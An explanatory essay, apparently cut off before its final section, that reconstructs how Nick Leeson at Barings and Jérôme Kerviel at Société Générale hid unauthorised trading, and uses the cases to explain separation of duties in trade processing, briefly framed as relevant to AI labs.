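# Rogue traders at Barings and Société Générale, and what separation of duties means for AI labs

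## How a trade is made, settled and checked

A rogue trader is an employee who takes market positions the employer has not authorised and hides them. Banks guard against this mainly by dividing up the work on each trade, so that the people who make the deals do not also record, pay for or check them. This follows a rule called separation of duties, under which no one person may both carry out a transaction and control the record or check of it. The rule applies wherever a few insiders handle something valuable, including at AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

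Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures subsidiary of Barings, a London merchant bank, and was in charge of both its trading and the office that processed its trades. His unauthorised positions cost £927 million and caused the bank to collapse in February 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, did not run the office that processed his trades, yet in January 2008 he was hiding a position of €49 billion. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing it, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his concealed profits from 2007, according to its internal inspectors' report, *Mission Green* (2008).

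### What the two men traded

Both traders dealt heavily in futures. A futures contract is an agreement, made on an exchange, to buy or sell something on a set date at a price fixed now. With futures on a share index, one side pays the other a set amount for each point the index moves, and no shares change hands. In 2007 the rate for the DAX, the index of leading German shares, was €25 a point, so with the index near 8,000, one contract represented about €200,000 of shares. The buyer gains when the index rises, and the seller gains when it falls. Holding either side without an offsetting position is called a directional position.

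The buyer puts up margin instead of paying the €200,000. Margin is money or securities to cover possible and actual losses. He makes a deposit at the start, then adds cash each day the price moves against him. He can therefore hold a very large position with a modest deposit.

An option gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price. The seller collects a fee and bears the loss if the market moves far enough in the buyer's favour. Leeson sold options on the Nikkei, the Japanese share index. The Reserve Bank of Australia points out that this exposed Barings's capital to unlimited loss. Kerviel's desk sold its clients "turbo warrants", options that lapse once the price crosses a set barrier, and bought the underlying shares or index to cover itself.

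Neither man was supposed to take much risk. Barings had authorised Leeson only for arbitrage, which means buying and selling near-identical assets at the same time to earn a small price difference. He was to trade the same futures on the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Kerviel was to quote prices for turbo warrants and, from July 2007, to do arbitrage on rival banks' warrants. An arbitrage book can hold enormous purchases and sales safely only because they nearly cancel. If one side is a fake entry in the computer, the book looks exactly the same, but nothing offsets the real trades on the other side.

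### From the order to the profit report

The trader belongs to the front office, the staff who make trades. The bank authorises him in advance by giving him a task and a limit (Kerviel's desk had a market-risk limit of €125 million), so nobody approves each trade. If he buys DAX futures, the bank has a contract once the exchange matches his order with a seller's. The clearing house, which guarantees the exchange's trades, then steps in between, so that buyer and seller each deal with it instead of each other. Banks often reach the clearing house through a member firm, the clearer.

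The trader or an assistant then books the trade by entering the contract, quantity, price, date and other party in the front office's computer system. The bank calculates its risk and profit from that entry, so a false entry makes both figures wrong. Middle-office staff check traders' entries, risks and daily results, and help to record trades. At Société Générale, a middle-office agent helped the trader with this daily paperwork and also made the first checks on the size of his positions and earnings. Although the agent reported to the operations division and not to the trading desk, helping a trader and checking him are awkward jobs to combine.

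Traders sometimes make mistakes, such as selling when the client wanted to buy. If the exchange will not undo the trade, the firm holds it in an error account until it can close it out. According to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, account 88888, in which Leeson hid his losses, was originally for the errors of inexperienced traders, and staff were supposed to close it each day.

The back office, the staff who confirm, settle and account for trades, then asks the other party directly to agree to the trade's terms. This is called confirmation. For futures, the clearer's daily record largely serves as confirmation. For a trade that two banks arrange privately, someone has to contact the other bank. Kerviel used two gaps in this check. Société Générale explains that banks normally confirm a trade with a distant start date only a few days before that date. Trades between two companies in its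 own group were not confirmed, and their accounts were compared only monthly.

When a trader buys an index future, the back office pays the deposit and meets the daily margin calls. By the time the contract expires or the trader sells out of it, these payments have already covered almost all of the change in price. That leaves little to pay at settlement, the exchange of money and assets that completes the trade. Settlement is a larger task for shares, because the bank has to deliver them or pay for them in full.

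The back office also reconciles the bank's record with one kept by a different party, here the clearer, by comparing the two and explaining every difference. According to the European Banking Authority, the 2010 guidelines on trading risk for European banks devote one of their seventeen principles to confirmation, settlement and reconciliation.

The last step is the daily profit report, which values every position at the closing price. Société Générale required the front office to approve each day's result within two days and to comment on any profit or loss above €500,000. Its rules also let a manager delegate the approval to the trader who had produced the result.

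The trader enters the booking, and the bank computes risk and profit figures from it. The confirmation, the clearer's statement and the demand for margin come from outside the bank. To hide a position, a trader has to keep the bank from using these outside records to correct its own.

### The four functions

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, sets the rules for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). GAO has managers divide four responsibilities among different people: authorising transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling related assets. On a trading floor, managers and risk staff authorise trades by setting limits within which the trader can commit the bank. The middle and back offices keep the record, and the back office moves the assets, which are mostly cash and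 securities. Other checks come from the people who confirm trades, reconcile records and review results. These roles don't match GAO's division perfectly because the trader usually makes the first entry in the record himself, which is one reason so much depends on the later checks.

The University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)* lists only authorisation, recording and custody of assets, but it states the purpose well: nobody's ordinary duties should allow them both to commit a fraud and to conceal it. With traders, a bank can do more to prevent the concealment than the fraud, because it employs them to commit its money quickly and some will at some point do so wrongly.

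David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the rule to computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security mostly concerns who may read data, while businesses care more about who may change it. They wanted commercial systems to let users alter important data only through approved programs that keep the books consistent, much as double-entry bookkeeping does. The system should also hold a list of which user may run which program on which data, with the permissions split so that no user can complete every step of a transaction alone. Their rules also barred anyone who certifies a program from running it.

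Software can check whether entries agree with one another, but generally not whether they match what happened. A fictitious trade, an entry for a trade that never took place, can balance to the cent. Having several people each handle the transaction at a different point provides some of the missing check. But this division of duties has to be built into the software as well as written in the manual. At Société Générale, one type of valuation adjustment was in principle reserved for trading assistants, but the system did not stop traders from entering it.

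Clark and Wilson's rules are probably not the only sensible way to build separation of duty into a computer system. In 1990 Nash and Poland described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that enforced separation of duty but did not meet those rules.

Two-person approval is a different safeguard from separation of duties, though people often mention them together. Under two-person approval, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls dual authorisation, an action goes ahead only when two authorised people approve it. The approvers share a single step and typically look at the same request. According to NIST's text on separation of duties, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, different people should perform different functions, and staff who administer access to a system should not also administer its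 audit.

A second signature can stop a payment before the money leaves, but it cannot stop a trade that nobody submits for signature or a false entry made afterwards. Separation of duties can catch both, though usually only once the bank holds the position, and then the delay costs money. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that a quarter of Barings's gross losses arose on a single day. Collusion can defeat either safeguard, so NIST suggests rotating the approvers, and GAO concedes that dividing duties cannot rule out fraud by employees who act together.

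### An invented example

Suppose a trader who has no authority to bet on the market buys 200 DAX futures at 8,000, a position worth €40 million. The index falls to 7,800. Each contract loses €25 per point, so he has lost €1 million (200 contracts × 200 points × €25), and tonight's profit report will show it. To hide the loss, he enters a fictitious sale of 200 of the same contracts to another bank, call it Northbank. He describes it as a large trade that the two firms agreed directly and then registered with the exchange. The system now counts 200 contracts bought and 200 sold, so the risk report shows a net position of zero.

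If he enters the false sale at 7,800, it would hide the position from then on but leave the €1 million loss visible. If he backdates the sale and enters 8,000, it shows a €1 million gain that cancels the loss, and the two entries keep cancelling each other out however the index moves. The bank still owns 200 contracts, though, and loses another €5,000 for every further point the index falls.

Northbank can expose the trader first, because the back office asks it to confirm that it bought 200 contracts and it has no record of the trade. The exchange's statement, which comes through the clearer, can also expose him. It lists 200 contracts bought and none sold, while the bank's own system shows a net position of nil. Société Générale's inspectors identified 24 fictitious trades this way when they compared the futures in the front-office system with the outside record for 18 January 2008. The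 margin payment would expose him too. The clearing house has collected €1 million as the index fell and still holds a deposit against 200 open contracts, but the bank's books show no position to pay for, so the accounts department has paid out €1 million with no loss to match it.

If the trader also handles the confirmations, he can file a forged reply from Northbank. But the next statement will still be 200 contracts out and the million will still be missing, so two people he does not control will have reason to ask why. If he also does the reconciliation, he can write off the 200 contracts as a timing difference or doctor the bank's copy of the statement. The only check left is then the payment, which will expose him if the treasurer asks which position needs the money, but not if the treasurer simply pays because futures desks always need margin.

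If he controls all three, nobody else inside the bank need ever see a contradiction. Northbank, the exchange and the clearer have accurate records, but they cannot see the bank's books. He is then limited by cash, because real losses require real payments and he has to keep finding pretexts for them. Leeson came close to this position. The British government told Parliament that he was both a trader and in charge of the back office (Hansard, 1995).

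A trader can get much the same result without controlling any of the checks if the people who run them bring their questions to him. Suppose a clerk finds a difference of 200 contracts and calls the desk. The trader says he booked the Northbank sale wrongly and will fix it. He cancels the entry and makes a new one with another date or counterparty, the difference drops off the list, and the clerk closes the query. Kerviel worked largely in this way. The duties are separate on the organisation chart, but the clerk has only asked the person under suspicion. This method leaves a trail of queries in other people's mailboxes, which a trader who controls the checks can avoid.

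Suppose, for illustration, that each check misses a false trade one time in ten and that the misses are independent. Then all three miss it one time in a thousand. If the trader answers for two of the checks, and a story that convinces one clerk also convinces the other, those two count as one, and the chance that all three miss the trade rises to about one in a hundred. If he answers for all three, it rises to one in ten. If he answers for only one, the other two still work as they should, and both would have to fail for the trade to go unnoticed.

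The checker can restore independence by asking the outside party instead. On a Saturday in January 2008, staff at Société Générale contacted the bank that Kerviel had named as the other side of his latest trades and found that the trades were fictitious.

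## One manager over both trading and settlement: Nick Leeson at Barings

Nick Leeson came from a modest background in a London suburb, did not go to university, and worked for Coutts and then Morgan Stanley, according to the École de Paris du management. He started at Barings as a settlements clerk, and the bank sent him to Jakarta to sort out problems in its back office there. Before he ran a dealing desk, he had worked on the records that are supposed to be used to catch a dishonest trader.

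Two official inquiries reconstructed what Leeson did next. Britain's Board of Banking Supervision produced the *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and two inspectors, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, wrote a report for Singapore's finance ministry. Neither inquiry had all the evidence, because Leeson declined to cooperate with the British board and legal obstacles kept some papers from passing between London and Singapore, according to Hansard. The case study *Not Just One Man* reproduces several of the British board's tables, and *Doubling* (Brown and Steenbeek, 2001) draws on the Singapore report for a statistical study of his trading.

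### How he came to run both offices

Barings Futures Singapore began trading on the Singapore International Monetary Exchange (SIMEX) on 1 July 1992, and Leeson ran both its trading and its accounting and settlement. The Singapore inspectors found that Barings saw no need to separate the jobs, because the office would only carry out orders that other Barings companies placed for their outside clients. This made some sense, because a client who has ordered 100 contracts knows how many he ordered and roughly what he should pay, and is likely to complain if the record is wrong.

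Many Japanese institutions soon set up their own dealing in Singapore, and Barings's securities company in Tokyo made up for the lost commission by trading with the group's own money. When the Osaka exchange tightened its rules, SIMEX became the easier and cheaper place to do part of that trading. By early 1993, Brown and Steenbeek report, Leeson was executing the group's own trades as well as its clients'. The group's own trades had no outside client to notice a wrong price or a missing contract. Leeson kept charge of both trading and settlement even after internal auditors asked the bank in August 1994 to separate them.

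As head of the back office, Leeson had the final say on payments, incoming and outgoing confirmations, reconciliations, accounting entries and position reports. He signed cheques and signed off the reconciliations with SIMEX and the firm's bank. He held three of the four responsibilities that GAO wants divided among different people, since he recorded transactions, reviewed them and handled the cash. London kept the fourth, authorisation, and exercised it by telling him what he could trade.

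Barings Futures sued Deloitte & Touche, its auditors for 1992 and 1993, and the High Court in London gave judgment in 2003. According to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)* (2003), the court found that one person commonly ran both trading and settlement at small Singapore brokers, and that this raised the risk of unauthorised trading only minimally. The judge was deciding how much danger an auditor should have foreseen, and presumably most people who hold both jobs never abuse them. But the double role could still matter a great deal once someone did. The court also held that the auditors' procedures would have detected any unauthorised trading except the kind hidden by fraudulently bringing balances to zero, which Leeson could do because he ran the ledger.

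### What Barings let him trade

Leeson was allowed only to execute clients' orders and to take positions as part of "switching", Barings' term for arbitrage between Singapore and the Japanese exchanges. (Brown and Steenbeek use the word for a related practice, filling a client's Osaka order in Singapore when the price was lower there and keeping most of the difference.) He traded futures on the Nikkei, Japanese government bonds and Euroyen, a short-term interest rate.

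An Osaka Nikkei contract was twice the size of a SIMEX one, at ¥1,000 per index point against ¥500. To arbitrage them, Leeson might buy 1,000 contracts in Osaka at 19,000 and sell 2,000 in Singapore at 19,010. If the two prices then converged, Barings would earn ¥10 million however the index had moved. The profit on each trade is tiny, so the volumes have to be large, and both exchanges require margin. Barings set no limit on the gross size of either side because it assumed they would cancel out.

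In the last weeks, the positions in Osaka and Singapore did not cancel out. Osaka published members' positions weekly, so anyone could see that Barings had bought heavily there. Leeson's managers believed he had offset those purchases by selling twice as many contracts in Singapore. On 24 February 1995, their reports showed 30,112 contracts sold on SIMEX, the Singapore exchange. At about that date, the hidden account held a bought position of 61,039 Nikkei contracts, worth some $7 billion.

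### Account 88888

Leeson opened the account on 3 July 1992, two days after the office began trading, and booked the first trade in it the same day. In his memoir he describes the account as a way to spare junior staff the consequences of their mistakes. The Singapore inspectors concluded that he could never have meant it only for errors, because so many trades went through it in the first month.

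The subsidiary's own books listed the account as an error account, while SIMEX's system listed it as a client account belonging to Barings in London. An exchange official who looked it up would therefore have thought its positions belonged to a customer, while a colleague in Singapore would have expected to find small mistakes waiting to be corrected.

Around 8 July Leeson asked a systems consultant, Edmund Wong, to remove account 88888 from the daily reports that the office sent electronically to London. It stayed out of them until the bank collapsed. *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995) reported, from documents prepared for the bank's administrators, that he gave staff standing instructions to shred one copy of the account's paperwork and hand him the other. The list of margin by account still included 88888, either because Leeson missed that file or because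 he could not do without it. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* states that the margin details reached Baring Securities every day.

Leeson needed authority over his office's reports to hide the account. A trader who ran only the dealing desk could have asked for an error account, since many desks have one. But he would have had to persuade the head of settlements to drop it from head office's reports five days after it opened, and the head of settlements would still have seen its contents every evening. The account's monthly total was 2,051 contracts in July 1992 and 96,121 in September 1994.

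### Profits from altered prices

Leeson put losses in an account hidden from London. He also used it to create profits in the accounts that London could see.

SIMEX let a member with matching buy and sell orders from two customers trade one against the other, which it called a cross trade. The member first had to call out the price three times in the pit, in case anyone else wanted the trade, and had to trade at the market price. Leeson crossed large numbers of contracts between account 88888 and the accounts in which Barings companies in Tokyo and London booked their arbitrage. On the floor these looked like proper trades. Afterwards he told the settlements staff to split each total into several smaller trades and enter them at other prices in Contac, the office's settlement system. The number of contracts still matched the exchange's figure, but the new prices moved money from 88888 to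 the arbitrage accounts.

On 23 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 3,000 Nikkei contracts from account 92000, Tokyo's arbitrage account, at 17,810, but the office's books recorded an average price of 18,815. The difference of 1,005 points, at ¥500 a point on 3,000 contracts, gave the arbitrage account about ¥1.5 billion that it had not earned, and 88888 took the loss. Barings owned both accounts, so it gained nothing overall. A second cross on the same day went the other way and took ¥1.36 billion back out of 92000. The British board's table lists five crosses between 20 and 26 January, which together added ¥2,245 million (more than $20 million) to the arbitrage account's profits. Splitting the totals helped the deception by making the trades appear to have happened at various times of day, as real arbitrage would.

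He also used crosses to move unhedged contracts from the Tokyo and London accounts into 88888 about thirty seconds before the close, so that the companies owning those accounts received reports showing a matching sale for every purchase. Sometimes he had such a trade entered in the books when none had taken place on the floor.

Anyone with access to the floor could have made the cross trades, but to change the prices afterwards, Leeson needed power over the clerks who kept the books and over whoever compared those books with SIMEX's. If a trader at another firm enters a wrong price and someone else does the reconciliation, that person has one record of 3,000 contracts at 17,810, another at 18,815, and a ¥1.5 billion difference to explain.

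Other people did some of this typing for Leeson. According to the administrators' documents that Gleeson and Eisenhammer obtained, his floor traders knew that much of the profitable arbitrage was "in fact a fiction". Several people handled the trades, as separation of duties would require, but this made little difference because they all took instructions from the man whose trades they were handling.

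### Selling options for cash

From October 1992 Leeson also sold Nikkei options through account 88888, although Barings had never allowed him to sell options. He sold few until the second half of 1993 and many more from January 1994, including 34,400 in November and December of that year.

Most of the sales were straddles. The seller of a straddle sells a call, the right to buy at a set price, and a put, the right to sell at the same price. Suppose that price is 19,500 and the buyer pays 1,000 points for the pair (the figures are invented). If the index finishes at exactly 19,500, both options expire worthless and the seller keeps all 1,000 points, or ¥500,000. He still makes a profit if it finishes anywhere between 18,500 and 20,500. At 17,500 he pays out 2,000 points, a net loss of 1,000, and he loses more if the index falls further. Leeson had set most of his straddles at prices between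 18,500 and 20,000, so he needed the market to stay roughly where it was.

Selling options appealed to Leeson because the buyer pays the premium at once. He credited these premiums to 88888 at the end of some months and years, including December 1993, to reduce or cancel the account's reported deficit. Crediting the premium alone left out the firm's obligation to the buyer. Properly kept books would set that obligation against the premium, so selling an option at a fair price would add no profit on the day. The sales improved his cash position less than his books, because SIMEX took back a similar amount as margin on the options, according to the Singapore inspectors.

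Selling the options also added a second bet to the first. By the inspectors' figures, the options were worth about $178 million at the end of December 1994 and showed a loss of about $108 million two months later.

Any trader on the SIMEX floor could have sold these options, which were traded openly there, but hiding them from London took control of the back office. An independent settlements manager would have seen from the exchange's first statement that Leeson was selling a product he had no permission to sell, and would have had no reason to post the premium against an old loss.

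### False entries overnight and at month end

Leeson often had staff record fictitious trades at the end of the day and reverse them when the market next opened, which reduced the margin that SIMEX demanded. In an example from the Singapore inspectors, a client has sold 30,000 contracts and account 88888 has bought 27,000, so SIMEX charges margin on 57,000. The staff then enter a fictitious sale of 26,000 in account 88888, which leaves it with only 1,000 bought. The exchange knows from its own trade records that the firm has sold 3,000 more contracts than it has bought. If the firm reports 1,000 bought, the exchange therefore assumes 4,000 sold and charges margin on 5,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the proper number. The Independent described the same practice, reporting that Leeson mainly netted the Tokyo arbitrage account against 88888.

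This depended on the daily position return to SIMEX, which the back office prepared. A trader without control of that office would have needed someone there to send the exchange a false return every evening.

Leeson used other entries to bring account 88888 to zero on reporting dates, when auditors and managers looked at balances. At the end of September 1992, he got Baring Securities in London to send him a payment. It reached the office's bank on 1 October, but he entered it in 88888 as received on 30 September. He repeated this in December. From February 1993, he cleared the account without a real payment. In most months, he had false entries made on the last day to cancel the balance and had them reversed the next day. For the end of December 1994, he invented an option trade, which left a gap in the accounts that the auditors soon questioned.

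A front-office trader could not have done this. His false bookings can change the bank's records of what it owns and what those holdings are worth, but they cannot record cash as having arrived at the bank. To do that he needs access to the ledger, and to hide it he also needs control of the bank reconciliation, because the bank statement shows the date as 1 October.

The High Court held that the auditor, Deloitte, was entitled to assume that an account with a nil balance held no open positions, so Leeson gained a lot by bringing the balance to nil. But the court found Deloitte negligent for accepting the September date without looking further into the explanation it received. The judge found that the account and the unauthorised trading would have come to light if Deloitte had not been negligent. The hidden loss at the end of 1992 was only about £2 million.

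### The losses

*Not Just One Man* gives the British board's comparison of the profits Leeson reported with his actual results.

| Period | Reported profit | Actual result | Cumulative loss at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | –£21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | –£185 million | £208 million |
| 1 January to 27 February 1995 | £18.6 million | –£619 million | £827 million |

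Closing out the positions after the collapse took the total to £927 million.

The Barings group's draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million after setting aside the same amount for bonuses. Leeson's managers had proposed paying him a bonus of $720,000 for the year. Subtracting the £185 million he lost that year turns the profit into a loss of £83 million. By the end of December, the hidden losses had used up well over half of Barings' recorded capital of about £350 million, though the Reserve Bank of Australia thinks the bank might have survived if they had been discovered then. Eight weeks later, the losses were more than twice the capital.

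Until October 1993, Leeson always won back what he had lost, according to Brown and Steenbeek, though the yearly figures don't show this. These recoveries may have led him to expect that he could win back later losses too.

When an earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, account 88888 had no net position in Nikkei futures, but it did hold the straddles, and the index began to slip below the range in which they made money. On Friday 20 January Leeson bought 10,814 futures for delivery in March. On Monday the Nikkei fell by about 1,000 points, which costs roughly ¥5.4 billion on a holding of that size. He kept buying, and the account held 27,158 March contracts by 27 January and 55,206 by 22 February, along with 5,640 for June. At that size, he gained or lost about ¥30 million for each point the index moved. He had also sold about 28,000 contracts on Japanese government bonds, which lost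 money as bond prices rose.

Leeson left the office on 23 February and fled. The South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse* reported that autumn that he was in a Frankfurt prison, fighting extradition to Singapore. He lost, and a Singapore court convicted him of deceiving Barings's auditors and cheating SIMEX. Both charges concerned what he told the people checking him. The court sentenced him to six and a half years, of which he served four, according to Human Factors 101.

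### Why hidden losses grow

An ordinary trading loss usually stops growing because it appears in the evening's profit report, a manager asks about it, and the trader closes the position or is told to. Leeson's managers read no report that showed his losses, so nobody told him to close his position. He could not easily close it himself either, because the loss would have stayed in the account and still needed a false entry every month. That loss was £23 million at the end of 1993 and £208 million a year later. He could empty the account without explaining it only by making a profit of the same size, which required a large position.

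A trader who doubles his position after each loss hopes to win the money back quickly. Suppose he buys 1,000 SIMEX contracts, the index falls 200 points at a time, and he doubles his holding after every fall. The first fall costs him ¥100 million.

| Total fall in the index | Total loss | Holding after doubling | Rise needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | ¥100 million | 2,000 contracts | 100 points |
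| 400 points | ¥300 million | 4,000 contracts | 150 points |
| 600 points | ¥700 million | 8,000 contracts | 175 points |
| 800 points | ¥1,500 million | 16,000 contracts | 187.5 points |

If he had kept his 1,000 contracts, he would be down ¥400 million after the fourth fall, and the market would have to regain all 800 points for him to break even. By doubling after each fall, he needs a rise of less than 200 points to break even, and a full 200-point rise leaves him ¥100 million ahead, however far the market has dropped.

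But after eight falls in a row he has lost ¥25.5 billion, and the next doubling would take him to 256,000 contracts, about four times what Leeson held at the end. If rises and falls are equally likely, the chance of eight straight falls is 1 in 256, and he gains ¥100 million in each of the other 255 cases. Those gains add up to ¥25.5 billion, equal to the loss in the one bad case, so on average the method earns nothing. Most people who watch him will see only the gains. Brown and Steenbeek point out that a doubler's returns are high and steady until the disaster, and look like skill.

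They first used the exchanges' own data to test whether Leeson traded this way. They reasoned that he had become so large a trader that his habits should show up in SIMEX's total volume. They related the daily volume of Nikkei futures to the previous day's return on the Nikkei minus the return on government bond futures, a rough measure of whether Leeson had made or lost money. They estimated the relationship separately for good and bad days, in three periods of about 75 trading days. If Leeson was doubling, there should be extra volume after bad days and little or none after good ones.

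Between November 1994 and the collapse, a bad day of one percentage point on this measure was associated with about 4,400 more contracts the next day, on a base of nearly 26,000. This result was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the estimate for good days was not. The analysis found no such pattern in bond futures.

This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it first looks. The estimate for bad days was almost as large between July and October 1994, but less precise. Between November and the collapse, volume also seems to have risen after good days, though the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and markets are often busy after a large move in either direction. Total volume also cannot show who was trading, and the paper says that "someone, probably Leeson" was doubling.

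Their second test is more convincing because it uses his own positions. The Singapore inspectors had published the daily holdings in 88888 for the last month, from late January to 24 February 1995. Brown and Steenbeek compared the growth of his combined Nikkei and bond position with his running profit or loss since 26 January. The position grew as his losses did, and the relationship was significant at the 1% level. He sold only when he was ahead, and only in modest amounts. His Nikkei holding went from 10,814 contracts to 27,158 in a week, and then to 60,846 in under four more weeks, although he did not double on a fixed schedule like the trader in the table.

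He may also have been buying futures to prop up the index, because he had sold nearly 33,000 puts, which cost him more as it fell. The purchases cannot have been a hedge for the puts, since a hedger would have sold futures. Brown and Steenbeek looked for signs that he moved the price, and found that SIMEX's Nikkei contract cost on average 0.7 points more than Osaka's between the earthquake and his departure, on an index near 18,000. Arbitrage by other firms would have carried much of any effect over to Osaka, so the gap is little help in judging whether he moved both markets together. If he was trying to prop up the index, he failed, and he kept buying as it fell.

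Most of the losses came late. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, at one point in early February Leeson had won back everything he had lost since the start of the year. The Singapore inspectors estimated that if Barings had found and stopped the trading at the end of January, it would have lost about a quarter of the final figure and could probably have survived as an independent company.

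## Knowing the controls without running them: Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel hid unauthorised positions at Société Générale from July 2005 until January 2008, because he knew what each department looked at and when. He did this without ever controlling settlement. Other departments confirmed his trades, paid for them, entered them in the accounts and reconciled the records. None of their staff reported to him, and they mostly did what their manuals required.

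Kerviel had learned the bank's controls while working in its middle office. According to the court that first tried him, the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris (2010), he joined the bank in August 2000 in the team that kept its reference data, then became a trading assistant, and moved to a trading desk in January 2005. The reference-data team set up products in the bank's systems and managed the "buffer", a holding file for trades that could not yet go to the back office because some detail was missing. Trading assistants entered trades for traders, calculated each trader's daily profit, and could adjust the figure by hand. As a trader, Kerviel put most of his false trades in the buffer and hid some of his largest profits with manual adjustments.

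*Back-office savvy aided SG fraud*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, quotes Christophe Mianné, the bank's head of equities and derivatives, as saying that Kerviel "knew perfectly how to hide the positions". Mianné also said Kerviel had back-office experience, though the court's summary of his career lists jobs in the middle office and none in the back office. Kerviel kept up his contacts, too. A senior operations manager told investigators that he got on well with the control departments, while the head of his desk found him quiet and reserved on the trading floor.

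### Separate departments with known dates

According to the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, the bank ran its checks on a fixed schedule. Every day, middle-office staff compared the trades in Eliot, the front-office system, with those in the back office's systems. For privately arranged trades, the back office handled confirmations and payments around the start date. At the end of every month except January and July, accountants compared the profit in the accounts with the profit in Eliot. They then checked that companies in the group had matching records of their trades with each other.

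The bank calculated each day's exposure from the positions in Eliot at 11 p.m., including any false trades Kerviel had entered by then. If a trade's start date was a month away, nobody would ask the other party about it for more than three weeks. A false trade therefore helped him the same night, and he could withdraw it before anyone asked for proof. The desk's €125 million limit also helped him because it applied only to the net position. As at Barings, no limit covered the gross size of either side.

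The French banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, later found shortcomings in the separation between the units that committed the bank to trades and those that validated and settled them. Even so, Kerviel had nothing like Leeson's power to have a clerk change the ledger.

### Trades that cancelled the risk

To cover a real position, Kerviel entered a fictitious trade of the same size in the opposite direction. Société Générale's inspectors found 947 such trades and warned that their list might be incomplete. Futures accounted for 620, shares for 248, forwards (contracts like futures that two parties arrange privately) for 61 and options for 18. Kerviel's entry in the field for the other party largely determined which department would look at the trade, and when.

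| Other party entered | Proper use of the entry | Check it avoided or put off | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pending", or nothing at all | The client or broker is not in the bank's database yet | The trade stays in the buffer, so the back office does not confirm or settle it | 689 |
| "Echu po" | Operations staff record that a share or warrant has expired or changed its terms | The back office looks at the trade only on the expiry date | 54 |
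| ClickOptions (a subsidiary) or ClickCLT | A real trade within the group | Nobody seeks confirmation, and the companies compare accounts once a month | 202 |
| Deutsche Bank | A real trade with another bank | Confirmation waits until about five days before the start date | 2 |

Some of the 358 trades with a blank field may have been mistakes, but the inspectors thought there were far too many for most to be innocent.

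Kerviel combined these entries with late start dates. In an illustration with invented dates, he enters a false purchase of shares from ClickOptions on 2 May, starting on 1 June. Payment is due that day, and the two companies will compare their accounts for the end of May. On 30 May he cancels the purchase and, before 11 p.m., replaces it with a false purchase of futures from a "pending" broker. That night's risk report still shows almost no exposure. When the accountants compare the two companies' books, the share purchase is in neither.

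Cancelling trades worked because it removed the discrepancy a clerk had to clear, and nobody examined cancelled trades. The bank also had no checks for late start dates, placeholder parties or very large face values. The inspectors thought such checks would probably have exposed him. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* (Davies, 2008) says the bank then limited face values and tightened confirmation of late-starting and internal trades. But in May 2008 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the bank still could not flag altered or cancelled trades throughout its fixed-income business.

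Kerviel also varied the type of false trade. The middle office divided its work by product, according to the inspectors' interim findings, attached to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). If he replaced a false share trade with a false futures trade, the next query would probably come from a different employee who had not heard his earlier explanation.

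Separation of duties made Kerviel's fraud more work. He had to hide a €30 billion position every night for months, and to replace each false trade by a set date. He took only four days' holiday in 2007. When he was late replacing a trade, somebody usually noticed, and the inspectors later counted 74 alerts about his trades.

### Pairs at false prices

A false purchase can offset a real sale only while the real position is open. Once the trader closes it, the profit or loss is final and shows in his results. To hide a profit then, Kerviel needed a false loss that created no exposure of its own. He made one by entering a purchase and a sale of the same quantity at different prices.

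In one case he recorded two fictitious trades in the German solar company Solarworld, a purchase of 2,266,500 shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. The quantities cancelled out, so the risk report showed no position, but the trades created a recorded loss of €10 a share, or about €22.7 million.

Société Générale's inspectors broke down the early 2007 results of his main client-trading portfolio, so the pair can be followed month by month (figures in millions of euros).

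| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real result | –15.7 | +45.0 | –27.8 |
| False forwards | +16.3 | –21.4 | +6.6 |
| Solarworld pair | 0 | –22.6 | +22.6 |
| Reported result | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.4 |

The inspectors' description of the Solarworld pair gives its date as 1 March, but the loss is in February's results. Their interim findings also list a false loss of almost the same size that was in place from 27 February to 25 March.

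Kerviel later told investigators that he had bet on a falling market early that year, closed the bet in late February with a gain of €28 million, and hidden the gain with false purchases and sales. He said he had not wanted to reveal how large his positions were. His account of the gain fits the table, which shows a real profit of about €29 million for January and February together.

Removing the pair in March reversed its loss, which put €22.6 million back into his results. He didn't need to hide that money again because it covered most of the loss on a new bet he had begun against the DAX. His reported results rose gently from month to month while the real ones swung by tens of millions of euros.

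The inspectors counted 115 transactions of this type. They probably counted purchases and sales separately, because their total includes eight forwards that the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris describes as four purchases and four sales. These eight were the largest, with a combined face value of €80 billion. Kerviel entered them in December 2007, with ClickOptions as the other party, to offset that year's hidden profit with a false loss of €1.47 billion.

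ClickOptions would not have recognised the forwards when the two companies compared accounts, so in the first days of January Kerviel had the other party changed to Baader, a small German broker. Baader had no agreement with the bank to exchange collateral, the security for what each side might owe the other, so Kerviel avoided a margin call on the fictitious trades. But without that agreement, the bank's risk systems treated the entire exposure to Baader as unsecured. This brought the trades to the attention of the staff who measured the risk of a counterparty's default, and the questions that followed led to his discovery.

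### Provisions timed to miss the month-end check

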